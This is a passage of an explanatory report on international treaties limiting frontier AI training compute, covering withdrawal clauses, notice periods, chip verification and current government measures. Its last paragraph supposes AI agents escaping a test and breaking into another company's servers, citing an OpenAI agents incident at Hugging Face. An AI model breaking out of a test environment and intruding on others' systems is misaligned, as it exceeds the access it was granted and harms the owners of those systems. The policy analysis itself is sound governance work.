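When the United States and Russia left the INF Treaty, they had to build new missiles or reveal ones they had already built in secret. A state that left an AI agreement like the MIRI draft would still have its chips, because the draft lets parties keep them to run existing models. It could begin a forbidden training run on the day its obligations ended. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take only about a month.

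Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such an agreement should end. He assumes that NATO members and China have accepted a compute limit, that some weaker countries have not, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. In his plan, the agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. These must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

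Finke argues against writing the conditions into the treaty at the start because experts do not yet agree on what would make advanced AI safe. A simple test, such as a period without AI accidents, would be easy to apply, but it would provide little evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A fixed end date alone would encourage companies to prepare for a burst of training as soon as it passed.

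A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up and started building, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 requires twelve. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years.

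Four months' notice may be enough against an outsider but gives little protection against a fellow member. A member that intends to leave already has data centres and can use the notice period to write code and collect data. The others would have time to prepare too, so several countries would probably start training at once. A longer notice period would give diplomats more time to prevent this, but a state that feared an outsider might break the agreement instead of waiting, as Ukraine did when it suspended the mine treaty. Finke would remove the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building leading AI.

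If chip meters need five and a half to eight years to be ready, the five-year agreement could also expire before its members had the tools to verify it properly. They would have to rely on inspections, chip registers and informants for the whole term, or start work on the meters well before signing.

### What governments have agreed

No government has yet accepted international verification of its AI development. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but Ansari notes that the law relies on the companies' own figures. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models only when developers agree.

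In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither measure limits chips, training or research, so neither side has anything to verify.

The channel could still help in an emergency. If agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Washington could warn Beijing that the attack was an accident and say how to stop it. A signed record from the chips, showing what the agents had been told to do, would make this easier for Beijing to believe, but Washington would have to be willing to share it.
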